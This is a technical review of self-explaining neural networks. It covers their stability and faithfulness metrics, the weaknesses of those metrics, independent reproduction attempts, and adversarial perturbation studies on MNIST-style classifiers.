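The stability test searches near an input x for the input x′ that makes the ratio

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

as large as possible. For post-hoc methods, the attributions take the place of θ and the raw inputs take the place of h. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, a companion paper, had used the raw-input version to show how fragile existing explanations were. In one example, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the classifier's probability moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels changed markedly.

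By this measure, the SENNs were consistently and substantially more stable than every post-hoc method. The comparison was uneven in several ways, though, and not all of them favored the SENNs.

The search for the largest ratio was stronger for the SENNs than for the post-hoc methods. No search is sure to find the largest ratio, and a weak one makes a method look more stable than it is. Because a SENN's explanation is differentiable, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow the gradient towards larger ratios, as attackers do to find images that fool a classifier. For the post-hoc methods they used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new input from the results so far. They allowed 40 tries for LIME, which is slow to run, and 200 for the rest. A longer search could only have made the post-hoc methods look less stable.

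The choice of numerator in the stability ratio helped the SENNs, because their relevance scores were compared with SHAP values, which are a kind of contribution. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024), a paper on survival prediction, gives the SHAP value for a linear model as the coefficient times the difference between the feature and its average. If the model has one feature and a coefficient of 2, the SHAP value changes by 2 when the feature changes by 1, so the stability ratio is 2. A SENN that had learned the same linear model would have a relevance score of 2 everywhere, and its ratio would be 0. The two images in the worked example are not neighbours, but the same arithmetic applies to them. With fixed relevance scores, the ratio between the 7 and the 2 is 0 for the relevance scores for "7" and 1.58 for the contributions to "7".

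LIME was also at a disadvantage because it fits its weights to random samples around the input, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed it 100 samples per explanation. Two runs on the same input can then give different weights, and dividing even a modest random difference by a tiny distance produces an enormous ratio. This may explain the results of Yoshikawa and Iwata, who measured stability between neighbouring test cases. On two of their datasets, LIME's average ratio exceeded 100,000 and 1,000,000, while their own model's was about 1.5. Getting two different explanations for the same case is a real problem for a user, but it is partly caused by using too few samples.

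When the concepts are learned, the ratio also depends on their arbitrary scale. Doubling every activation and halving every relevance score leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the ratio by four. The ratio can also be infinite, because the architecture allows two nearby images to have identical activations but different relevance scores. A finite estimate for an image network may therefore partly reflect where the search stopped.

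The robustness loss trains a SENN for nearly the same property that the test measures, while the post-hoc methods explained models trained without that loss. On the UCI data in the companion paper, LIME and SHAP explained random forests, whose predictions change in jumps.

Comparing SENNs with each other gives cleaner evidence. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, raising λ made the relevance scores more stable but eventually lowered accuracy. A mild penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it also reduced overfitting. On MNIST, a network without the penalty gave variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of one image, and a λ of just 0.0002 made them more consistent. So the robustness loss stabilizes explanations near a given input, as intended, but the size of the advantage over LIME and SHAP is much less certain.

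Nowosadko and colleagues still use a ratio of this kind to define stability for their mobile-network controller, and they adjust stability through λ. However, their printed formula has the network's output f in the numerator instead of θ. Taken literally, it measures how fast the predictions change, not how fast the explanations change.

### A constant explanation gets the best score

In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value of the ratio is ideal, and they use it only to rank methods. But their ranking puts the lowest value first, and any network with constant relevance scores attains the lowest possible value, 0. They did not intend to favor constant scores. They chose a local measure because they saw no reason why distant inputs should have similar explanations. Because the measure doesn't compare distant inputs, it can't distinguish a network whose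 relevance scores vary smoothly over the data from one whose scores never change.

A NeurIPS referee came close to this point, objecting that computing θ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability" and that the bound on θ makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around each input. The referee argued that a person needs to compare an input with the whole range of data to learn why it gets its particular output.

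Yoshikawa and Iwata left models with global weights out of their stability table because the scores of such models are "obviously zero", meaning perfectly stable. One of these was ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. On a digit dataset, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, its mean squared error was 0.398, about five times the 0.078 of their own model.

Yoshikawa and Iwata's faithfulness test does not supply the missing check, because a model that gives every input the same relevances can still score perfectly. In a linear regression on centred features, setting a feature to zero changes the output by exactly that feature's contribution, so ridge regression would have perfect faithfulness as well as perfect stability. The one global model they tested, a Gaussian process that assigns each feature a single relevance for all inputs, did badly, scoring between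 −0.06 and 0.59. They attribute this to the shared relevances, but those relevances only describe how strongly each feature affects the similarity between two cases. The model does not use them as coefficients to compute its prediction.

CoxSE shows what happens as a network approaches that limit. Survival models estimate the risk of an event, such as death, over time. The standard one, the Cox model, multiplies a baseline risk by e raised to a weighted sum of the patient's features. Alabdallah and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a SENN's weights, which depend on the input. They used raw features as concepts and kept the robustness loss. They measured stability by the angle between the explanations of neighbouring patients, because only the order of the predicted risks matters in a Cox model, not their scale.

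The ordinary Cox model had the most stable explanations because it gives everyone the same one. CoxSE's explanations were more stable than SHAP explanations of a black-box network. Alabdallah and colleagues add that a very strong robustness penalty turns CoxSE into a linear model, with "the least flexibility and best stability".

The table compares how well the two models rank patients. Each score is the percentage of comparable pairs that the model orders correctly, and 50 is chance. The last column shows the weight that Alabdallah and colleagues selected for CoxSE's robustness loss using cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

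| Dataset | Cox model | CoxSE | Weight of robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear risk | 67.67 | 67.68 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic, squared features | 50.07 | 75.29 | 0.000003 |
| Synthetic, squares and one interaction | 50.01 | 77.93 | 0.00001 |
| FLCHAIN, a blood-test study | 78.33 | 78.57 | 0.00004 |
| SEER, a US cancer registry | 80.05 | 84.37 | 0.00001 |

On two synthetic datasets, the model with the most stable explanations predicted no better than chance. Cross-validation selected a strong robustness penalty only where the true risk was linear, and a tiny one everywhere else. This is because the robustness loss can penalize correct weights when the risk is nonlinear. For example, to produce 3x², the weight on x has to be 3x, but the slope of 3x² is 6x, so the loss penalizes the correct weight. On FLCHAIN, a nearly linear model would have been accurate enough, so accuracy would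 have given little sign that the weights no longer varied from patient to patient.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, state the general problem: the explanation that minimizes sensitivity to small changes in the input is a "vacuous constant explanation". They therefore pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity. It takes a meaningful change I to the input, such as setting some features to a baseline value, and compares the change in output that the explanation φ implies with the one that occurs:

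infidelity = average of (Iᵀφ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Suppose f(x) = x² and the change sets x to zero. The explanation φ(x) = x has zero infidelity, because x times φ(x) equals x², the amount by which f falls, and its stability ratio is 1. The constant explanation φ(x) = 2 has a better stability ratio, 0, but its infidelity is 1 at x = 1 and 9 at x = 3, which shows that it is unfaithful at those points.

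Lower sensitivity can still be an improvement, because some of the variation that a stability score penalizes is noise. Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient explanations over noisy copies of each MNIST image, which reduced the explanations' sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

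For a SENN with learned concepts, however, both measures may fail at once. If θ is constant, sensitivity is zero. The class scores are also linear in the concepts, so the relevance scores perfectly predict the effect of any change to the activations, and infidelity is zero too. Accuracy may not reveal the problem either, so detecting a constant θ requires directly measuring how much θ changes with the input.

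### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raise a different objection to the 2018 ratio, which is that it treats two inputs as similar if their features are close, even when the model processes them differently. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and found close neighbours that got the same predicted class but had very different representations inside the network. They argue that a faithful explanation should differ between such neighbours, and that a measure should therefore not penalize the difference.

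Three proposed ratios measure stability by dividing the percentage change in the explanation by another change. Relative input stability divides it by the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability by the percentage change in the network's hidden layer, and relative output stability by the change in the network's class scores before the softmax. All three compare an input only with neighbours that have the same predicted class. In relative representation stability, a large change in the explanation counts for less if the hidden layer has also changed a lot.

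The 2018 ratio already made part of this correction for SENNs, because it divides the change in relevance scores by the change in concepts, which are an internal representation. The percentages are the more useful addition. If the concepts serve as the representation, doubling their activations and halving the relevance scores no longer affects the result, and methods with attributions of different sizes become easier to compare. However, percentages also give small scores as much weight as large ones. A relevance score that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 has changed by 100%, the same as one that goes from 2 to 4.

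Agarwal and colleagues tested the ratios on three datasets, including COMPAS, with 100 test cases and 50 altered copies of each. They compared six explanation methods and a control that assigned importance randomly. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best, by an average of 12.7% on the representation version of the ratio. They did not test a SENN. A constant nonzero explanation would have beaten SmoothGrad on all three ratios, because the numerator would still be zero.

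### From deletion to reconstruction

Faithfulness measures have changed more than stability measures. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), argue that researchers should stop using deletion tests to evaluate post-hoc concept methods. These methods look for concepts in a layer of a trained image classifier, usually the last, and score each concept's importance for each class. To delete a concept, researchers have greyed out the matching pixels, zeroed some of the classifier's weights or set the concept itself to zero.

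Kumar and Ahuja object that none of these operations is sure to remove the whole concept and leave the others untouched. The result may also be unlike anything in the data, and they argue that a highly nonlinear model behaves unpredictably on such inputs. Earlier researchers had exploited this to build models whose use of an undesirable feature LIME and SHAP failed to detect. These arguments come largely from work on pixel and feature attributions, and Kumar and Ahuja did not include deletion tests in their own experimental comparison.

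Their alternative checks whether the explanation is enough to reconstruct the classifier's output. For each class, the reconstruction multiplies every concept's activation by its importance and adds up the products. It has no learned parameters of its own. They insist on this simplicity because a reader has to make the same step mentally, and a more powerful reconstruction could supply information that the explanation lacks. The error is half the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the original and reconstructed probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap.

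To test the measure, they used a classifier whose last layer is linear, so that the layer's weights provide a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and later the concepts as well. A sound measure should report no error at first and more error after each replacement. They compared their measure with two older ones, which reconstruct the classifier's hidden layer and ignore the importances.

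| Explanation | Kumar and Ahuja: error in probabilities | ICE measure: agreement on top class | C-SHAP measure: agreement on top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

The ICE measure did not detect the random importances at all. The C-SHAP measure, which trains a small network of about a million parameters to do the reconstruction, scored the random concepts best. Agreement on the top class was a poor test of the importances even for the simple reconstruction, which picked the same class as the classifier 97.5% of the time when the importances were random.

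Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods with five concepts per class. On object recognition, a sparse autoencoder, which represents each image by a few active features out of a larger learned set, had the lowest error, 0.195. CRAFT, which had done well in an earlier deletion test, had an error of 0.878.

A SENN would score a perfect 0 whether or not it had learned anything, because it computes its class scores by adding up its activations times its relevance scores. Kumar and Ahuja accordingly cite SENNs among the models that need no faithfulness check. That is right for a reader who has the activations and relevance scores for every class, but the relevance scores alone may not show which class the network favors. In the worked example, they add up to 1.5 for both "7" and "2", although the network gives "7" a probability of 0.88.

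The objections to deletion apply only partly to SENNs. Setting a SENN's coefficient to zero removes exactly one term, and only a sum and a softmax come after it, so no opaque network has to process a strange input. But the remaining terms may form a combination that never occurred in training. Suppose that every 7 in the training data has both a diagonal stroke and a horizontal dash, and the network has a concept for each. Deleting the stroke's term leaves the dash's term in place, with a relevance score that the parametrizer computed from an image that still contained the stroke. Erasing the stroke from the image might change the dash's relevance score, and perhaps its activation. The drop in probability therefore correctly measures how much the stroke's term mattered in this sum, but it does not predict what the network would do with the altered image.

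Zero may also be a poor way to represent absence. If an encoder's activations for a concept always lie between 0.5 and 0.9, the concept's contribution is zero only when its relevance score is zero. On standardized tabular data, zero is a feature's average value, so deleting a feature compares a person with someone who is average on that feature.

The check with random concepts is uninformative for a SENN. It works for post-hoc methods because the classifier stays fixed, so the contributions of random concepts no longer add up to its output. With a SENN, an experimenter could replace the encoder with a frozen random one and retrain the parametrizer. The contributions would again add up exactly to the output, and the explanation would count as perfectly faithful even if no one could say what any of the concepts stood for.

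## Independent attempts to reproduce the explanations

In 2020 four graduate students at the University of Amsterdam, Omar Elbaghdadi, Aman Hussain, Christoph Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, trained a SENN for a course project to see whether its concepts made sense. Code for the model was already public, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not officially released it with their paper, and the students thought it contained a major bug. They therefore rewrote the model from scratch, following the paper, and published their version as a software package with documentation, *Welcome to SENN's documentation!* (Hussain, Hoenes and colleagues, 2020).

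Independent teams achieved accuracy close to the original. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the summary that accompanies the Amsterdam students' code, reports 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, compared with the original 99.03% and 82.02%. In *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Günther, Höhn and Schnuck trained a SENN that reached 98.89% on MNIST. The Amsterdam students add that such scores are little evidence of whether SENNs can match the best ordinary networks, because both datasets are easy. *Q-SENN*, which proposes a successor for more complex image datasets, states that the first versions "lack accuracy and general applicability".

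### The price of stability

When the students raised λ, the weight of the robustness loss, accuracy fell by significantly more than it had in the 2018 paper. In that paper, accuracy on MNIST was only 0.41 percentage points lower with the strongest penalty than with none. The students' write-up, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, does not give the size of the larger drop.

Part of the difference could come from how each implementation scales the robustness loss. Summing it over pixels and classes makes λ = 1 a much heavier penalty than averaging it does. On COMPAS, a drop of a few points in accuracy would not be surprising in any case, since a strong penalty pushes the model towards logistic regression. A large drop on MNIST would be more informative, because it would mean training had failed to find an encoder good enough to make up for constant relevance scores.

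A more recent SENN, the mobile-network controller of Nowosadko and colleagues, also performed worse when trained to give more stable explanations. With λ at 0.001 it performed about as well as an ordinary deep network (an average return of 1.805 against 1.803) and much better than the best rule of thumb in use (1.428). Performance fell roughly linearly as λ rose. Nowosadko and colleagues write that it also fell as the Lipschitz constant increased, which is puzzling because a heavier penalty should make that constant smaller.

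### Explanations that rarely made sense

The students' main complaint was that they had trouble finding examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they did find were not typical of what the network produced. They concluded that good explanations were "in that sense, not reproducible".

The students give no count of good and bad explanations and no rule for telling them apart, and the only judges were the four people who had built the model. But the original evidence is no stronger. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also judged by eye, and the two digits they discuss show only that a SENN can produce a plausible explanation. The students searched through many explanations, so their findings are better evidence of how often it does, even without a count. They thought it would be "too harsh and unfair" to call the original results invalid, since many factors affect an experiment, and they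 asked for more experiments.

They put much of the blame on how a SENN learns and displays its concepts. One objection was that showing the highest-scoring images, and not the lowest, is arbitrary. The sign of a concept is also arbitrary in training, unless the designer forces activations to be positive. Suppose that an encoder reverses the sign of concept 3 on every image, and the parametrizer reverses the sign of that concept's relevance scores. The contributions, predictions and robustness loss all stay the same, and the decoder can easily adapt. But the images that used to be at the bottom of the ranking are now at the top, so a user who would have seen a grid of 7's and thought "diagonal stroke" might now see a grid of 0's and think "round".

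Their other objection was that sparsity does not guarantee distinct concepts. Two concepts can both stand for diagonal strokes without being active together, if one responds to 7s and the other to 2s. Sparsity may even encourage the blended concepts that the students complained of. A network needs two activations to describe a thick, round digit if it has separate concepts for thickness and roundness, but only one if it has merged them.

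The penalty may also have been too weak to have much effect. The sample settings published with the students' code set its weight to 0.00002, the same as in 2018, and the weight of the whole concept loss to 1.

### DiSENN

To address this, the students replaced the concept encoder with a β-VAE, a kind of variational autoencoder, and kept the rest of the model. They called the result DiSENN, for disentangled SENN.

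An ordinary autoencoder turns an image into one number per concept. A variational autoencoder turns it into a normal distribution per concept, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from random draws. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from a standard normal one. If μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every image, the divergence is zero and the concept carries no information. If μᵢ = 2 and σᵢ = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. Setting β to 4, as in the students' sample settings, raises it to 9.3, so the encoder has to limit how much information it records.

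The students justify this encoder by arguing that the factors behind real images, such as an object's shape and the light falling on it, tend to vary independently. The dimensions of a standard normal distribution are also independent, so pushing the concepts towards that distribution should encourage each of them to capture one factor.

But independence does not determine which factors the concepts capture. Suppose a digit's width w and slant s are independent standard normal variables. Then (w + s)/√2 and (w − s)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. An encoder that recorded these two mixtures would fit the target distribution just as well as one that recorded width and slant, but neither of its concepts would have a simple name. If training favors width and slant over the mixtures, the cause must be something other than the target distribution, such as the separate noise that the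 encoder adds to each dimension.

DiSENN also displays its concepts differently. It encodes the image, varies one concept's activation in even steps from below its actual value to above it while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. The user sees a row of gradually changing digits. In one of the students' figures, the digit's width changes along the first row and its angle along the second.

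This answers the first objection well. Reversing a concept's sign only reverses the order of the row, and the user can see what an intermediate activation looks like. But the pictures come from the decoder, which is not used for classification. A decoder could draw a smooth change of slant that the encoder would not represent as a change in that concept alone. Passing the drawn images back through the encoder would test this, but the students do not mention such a test in their write-up.

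The students' worked example is a 7. Across the row for one concept, a round blob opens at its left corner, becomes a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. As the students expected, this concept counted for "7" and against "5". But a concept that passes through three shapes is hard to name, and two of the concepts in the same figure visibly overlapped. The students concluded that DiSENN had reduced the problem but had not solved it, and that further progress depended on research into disentanglement. They suggested testing the model on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes whose true factors are known.

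### VaeSENN

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, an earlier post by Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, proposes VaeSENN, a model intended to keep features irrelevant to the prediction, such as a digit's slant, out of the concepts, which disentanglement alone does not do. VaeSENN uses two β-VAEs in sequence. The first learns the "style" of an image. Its decoder receives the correct label along with the style code, so the code need not encode which digit it is. The second learns the concepts, and its decoder also receives the style code, so the concepts need not encode slant or stroke thickness. The classifier uses only the concepts.

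To see whether the first stage worked, the team gave the style decoder the label "4" and varied one entry of the style code at a time. Two entries appeared to rotate the digit, and another moved its horizontal bar up and down.

If the style code captures everything about an image except its label, the second decoder needs only the label from the concepts, and the β-VAE penalty discourages them from encoding anything more. In the extreme case, the explanation for a 7 would be that the image scores high on being a 7. VaeSENN therefore risks restating the prediction, whereas DiSENN risks describing features that do not affect it.

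The team found that VaeSENN and a SENN had comparable accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 1. They then plotted each model's concept activations for 4,000 test images in two dimensions, using principal component analysis and t-SNE. The SENN's concept space appeared to have gaps, and VaeSENN's was smoother. They also added random noise to the concepts of ten images and decoded the results, which looked better for VaeSENN.

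Both outcomes follow largely from the design, as the team acknowledges for the plots. Training pushes a variational encoder's concepts towards a smooth, bell-shaped distribution and exposes its decoder to noisy activations, whereas a SENN's decoder is trained without noise. The same amount of noise may also be small relative to the spread of one model's activations and large relative to the other's. A smooth concept space makes rows of gradually changing digits possible, but nobody tested whether people understood VaeSENN's concepts any better.

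The team saw no clear advantage in diversity. VaeSENN's concepts separated the ten digits into groups, but so did the ordinary SENN's concepts in the later plots of Günther and colleagues. Plots of this kind cannot show whether each concept has a distinct meaning, because both plotting methods give essentially the same picture if one rotates the whole concept space, which would mix every concept with the others. The team called this way of judging disentanglement a possible over-simplification and recommended proper measures.

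Their later post deals with a different weakness. In the SENN they had trained, small changes to an image could often turn its concepts into those of another digit. They responded with VSiamSENN, whose encoder learns from three images at a time. Training pulls together the concepts of two images of the same digit, pushes away those of a different digit, and penalises concepts that change quickly with the pixels. Small changes then rarely turned an image's concepts into those of another digit, and accuracy was 99.03%. However, the concepts may be less informative, since concepts that are alike for all 7's explain less about why one 7 differs from another.

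### A test with a misleading cue

*Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, which Gandini and Genoni wrote for a 2024–25 course at the University of Trento, compares a SENN's explanations with those of LIME and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The study uses ordinary MNIST and a "confounded" version. A confounder is a cue that correlates with the label but isn't part of its meaning, such as a grey patch whose shade depends on the digit. A network that learns the cue does well until the cue is missing or wrong. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

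Accuracy was 98.9% on ordinary MNIST and 34% on the confounded version. The project summary does not describe the confounder or how it differed between training and testing, so the 34% is hard to interpret. If the cue gave away the label in training and was random in testing, a network that relied on it completely would score about 10%, and one that ignored it would score about 99%. A score of 34% would then suggest heavy but not total reliance on the cue. Either way, the score reflects how much the cue reduced the classifier's accuracy, not how good the explanations were.

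Gandini and Genoni report that LIME and Integrated Gradients revealed the reliance on the cue, while the SENN failed to provide meaningful explanations. Their analysis was mainly qualitative. The result is plausible, because a pixel map can highlight a patch in the corner, whereas a SENN displays whole images beside a relevance score. If every 7 shown has the same patch, the user still has to guess whether the concept represents the patch or the stroke.

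Gandini and Genoni's project is weaker support for the Amsterdam findings than it appears, because they credit the Amsterdam code. Their 98.9% is not a separate reproduction, and any error in that code could have affected both projects. Günther, Höhn and Schnuck seem to have worked independently, since neither of their posts cites the Amsterdam report. They also concluded that an autoencoder trained for reconstruction does not reliably produce distinct, readable concepts, and they chose the same first remedy. But they did not examine how often a SENN's explanations make sense, so the claim that good ones are rare still rests mostly on the Amsterdam students' judgment. Unlike Gandini and Genoni, both the Amsterdam students and Günther's team had a replacement to promote.

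### How much the relevance scores varied

The reproductions provide much less evidence about relevance scores. Neither the Amsterdam write-up nor the posts by Günther, Höhn and Schnuck measure how much the scores for a given class differ from one image to another. The students' DiSENN example only compares "7" with "5" on a single image, and relevance scores that were the same for every image could produce that contrast too.

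Nowosadko and colleagues came closest to a measurement. They used the controller's thirteen inputs instead of learned concepts, which they call "often dubious". For each action, they grouped the controller's decisions by their sway scores into two to six clusters. They rated the clusters by silhouette score, which is high when decisions lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. The score rose significantly with λ.

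Explanations could fall into a few tight groups because the relevance scores change between types of situation and stay steady within each type, or because the relevance scores are constant. If they are constant, each sway score for a given action depends only on the corresponding input, and some inputs, such as whether a device is connected to a station, already divide the cases into groups. Clustering the relevance scores themselves would distinguish the two possibilities.

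Nowosadko and colleagues also added a constant term for each action, hoping it would capture the controller's general preferences so that the relevance scores would reflect what was specific to each situation. The constants did indicate which actions the controller would choose more often, but adding them did not significantly change the relevance scores.

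## Perturbation experiments: concepts shift while relevance scores barely move

The reproductions left open whether a SENN's relevance scores respond to the image, but an experiment designed to break the explanations provides some evidence. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, made small changes to MNIST images so that the network still recognised the digit but gave a different explanation. The concept activations changed a great deal, but the relevance scores hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had not expected the scores to be so stable and did not explain why they were.

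### A 9 with the concepts of a 2

They trained a SENN with twelve concepts, using code from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Ordinary images of a 9 and a 2 had clearly different activations. They then searched for a small change to the 9 that would bring its activations close to the 2's without changing the predicted digit. In the example they print, the altered image still looks like a 9 and the network still classifies it as one, but its activations resemble those of the 2, which would puzzle anyone who relied on the explanation.

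To find out how often this works, Zheng and colleagues compared three distances over the whole test set. Each is a distance between two sets of concept activations:

- The in-class distance runs from an image to the nearest image of the same digit.
- The out-class distance runs from an image to the nearest image of a different digit.
- The adversarial out-class distance also runs to an image of a different digit, but only after the search has altered the first image to bring the two as close as possible, with the predicted digit unchanged.

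In-class distances were much smaller than out-class distances, so the concepts do group ordinary images sensibly by digit. But the adversarial distances were even smaller. An altered 9 typically ended up closer to an image of some other digit than an ordinary 9 is to the nearest other 9. If anything, this comparison overstates the adversarial distances, because their nearest neighbours were chosen from only 100 random test images, while those for the in-class and out-class distances were chosen from all the test images.

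### Why the relevance scores may have stayed put

Zheng and colleagues expected the parametrizer to respond to the altered 9 as if it were a 2, since the image now had the features of a 2. Instead, the relevance scores were "generally unaffected", which they said "warrants further exploration". They do not report how much the scores moved, and they print only one example with this remark. They also do not report the strength of the robustness loss, which matters because constant scores minimise that loss.

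Their expectation could not have been fully met. An image with both the activations and the relevance scores of a 2 would also have the class scores of a 2, so the network would classify it as a 2. The search ruled out such images by requiring the prediction to stay the same.

The architecture also makes the result less surprising. The parametrizer computes relevance scores from the pixels, which still showed a 9. The search rewarded changes only in the activations, and the robustness loss trains the relevance scores to stay steady under small changes. A network that weights concepts quite differently for 9's and 2's could therefore still produce the result Zheng and colleagues observed.

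A network with constant relevance scores could also keep its prediction while a perturbation moves one image's concept activations towards another's, but only up to a point. In the worked example with fixed relevance scores, the 7 has activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the 2 has (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The network predicts "7" only while the first activation is larger than the second, so a perturbation that keeps the prediction can move the 7's activations at most halfway towards the 2's, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), where both classes score 0.7. The activations could move closer without changing the prediction only if the relevance scores for the two images differed.

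The altered MNIST images got very close to images of other digits, which is some evidence against fully constant relevance scores. This evidence is inconclusive because the adversarial distance measures only the closest match, which favours images that were already near the boundary between two digits. The observations would also fit one fixed set of relevance scores per digit.

The 2018 stability measure does not detect this problem. It divides by the change in concept activations, so the more the concepts shift while the relevance scores stay the same, the more stable the explanation appears. A single cap for all inputs, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rejected as too strict, would rule out the extreme case. An altered 9 with exactly the activations of a 2 would also need the relevance scores of a 2, so the network would have to classify it as a 2.

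### Constant weights and changing explanations

The second model that Zheng and colleagues tested, PrototypeDL, has constant weights by design. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which classifies an image by comparing it with learned prototypes. An encoder compresses the image into 40 numbers, and the network computes the squared distance from this code to each of 15 prototypes. Each class score is a weighted sum of these distances, with one weight for each prototype and class. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture. Two terms in the training loss keep every prototype close to some training image and every training image close to some prototype, so that the pictures look like real digits.

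In SENN terms, PrototypeDL's distances are the concept activations and its table holds the relevance scores. The table is the same for every image, so its stability score is perfect.

The explanations still changed. Zheng and colleagues searched for small changes that would move an image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards those of other digits, again without changing the prediction. Nearly all the unaltered test images were closer to the prototypes of the correct digit than to those of any other. After the changes, the distances to the correct digit's prototypes had almost the same distribution as the distances to the closest wrong digit's prototypes.

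In one example, a 2 started at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype of a 2. After the perturbation, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the closest 2 was at 1.12. The network still predicted "2". In four of the five printed examples, including this one, the nearest prototype after the perturbation is a different digit from the one the network predicts. The exception is a 7 that moved away from the 7 prototypes but still had a 7 as its nearest prototype.

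The network can predict "2" for an image whose nearest prototype is a 0 because the prediction depends on the distances to all 15 prototypes. Li and colleagues describe a simpler version, with one prototype per class and fixed weights, that always chooses the class of the nearest prototype, so this mismatch cannot occur. In the full model, "this looks most like a 0" is a poor summary of the calculation, although the calculation itself can still be inspected.

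Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, report that other researchers blame the fragility of post-hoc explanations on a gap between predictions and explanations. Whether the same is true of self-explaining models is, they say, an open question. In a SENN or PrototypeDL, the altered activations are the ones that produced the prediction, so the gap is instead between the activations and what a person takes them to mean.

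Zheng and colleagues therefore trace the weakness to the first stage of both models. They suggest training the encoder on perturbed images, or adding a condition, absent from the 2018 definition, that limits how fast the concepts can change with the pixels.

### From crafted changes to ordinary images

These experiments search for the worst case, and an ordinary handwritten digit is very unlikely to contain the particular pattern of changes the search finds. The results therefore don't show how often explanations go wrong on ordinary images. The changes were also not tiny. Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by up to 0.3, which in PrototypeDL, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, is almost a third of the way from black to white.

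The experiment provides even less evidence about relevance scores on ordinary images. Scores that stay the same when a 9 changes slightly may still differ between 9s written by two people, or between a 9 and a 4. Zheng and colleagues measured how far apart ordinary images are in their concepts, but not in their relevance scores.

There is evidence that concepts also shift under more realistic changes to the input. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, a later prototype network that compares patches of a photograph with learned patches. It might classify a bird by matching its head to the head of a bird in the training set. By adding noise too faint for people to see, they made the network match the prototype of a head to a bird's stomach, while it still classified the bird correctly.

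Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment used JPEG compression instead of crafted noise. They trained the network on photographs of 200 bird species, with the images of 100 species strongly compressed. When they tested it on uncompressed images of those 100 species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although people can barely see the difference. The network had learned to use traces of compression, which the pictures of matching patches did not reveal. Compression of this kind can easily enter a dataset when the images come from several sources. But the researchers planted this cue, so the experiment shows that ordinary processing can make the explanations misleading, not that it usually does. Training on noisy or altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

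Perturbations can also help a reader find out what a concept means. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks that compare parts of images, points out that a similarity score does not show whether colour or shape produced it. It suggests, among other things, changing only the colour to see whether the prototype still responds. For a SENN, removing the dash from a 7 but keeping the diagonal stroke would help decide between the two readings of concept 3 in the 2018 paper.

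### Which part of a SENN fails first?

In the preprint *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Harvard students Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov perturbed the parts of a SENN separately and measured its accuracy. They used the Amsterdam code, five concepts and 1,000 MNIST images.

When Pepe and colleagues used the concept encoder to choose the changes to the image, accuracy fell steadily as the changes grew. When they used the parametrizer, accuracy held up until the changes reached about half the full range of pixel values, then dropped quickly. They argue that the encoder's changes resemble parts of digits and so push the network towards one wrong answer, while the parametrizer's at first look like random noise and affect all classes about equally. The gaps between the predicted probabilities are consistent with this explanation.

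Pepe and colleagues measured accuracy, not changes in the relevance scores, and the altered image also passed through the encoder, so the parametrizer result does not show that the scores ignore the input. Giving the altered image to the parametrizer and the original to the encoder would separate the two effects. Pepe and colleagues also describe the parametrizer as a second autoencoder with its own reconstruction loss. The parametrizer in the 2018 design has no decoder or reconstruction loss, so it is unclear what this attack optimised.

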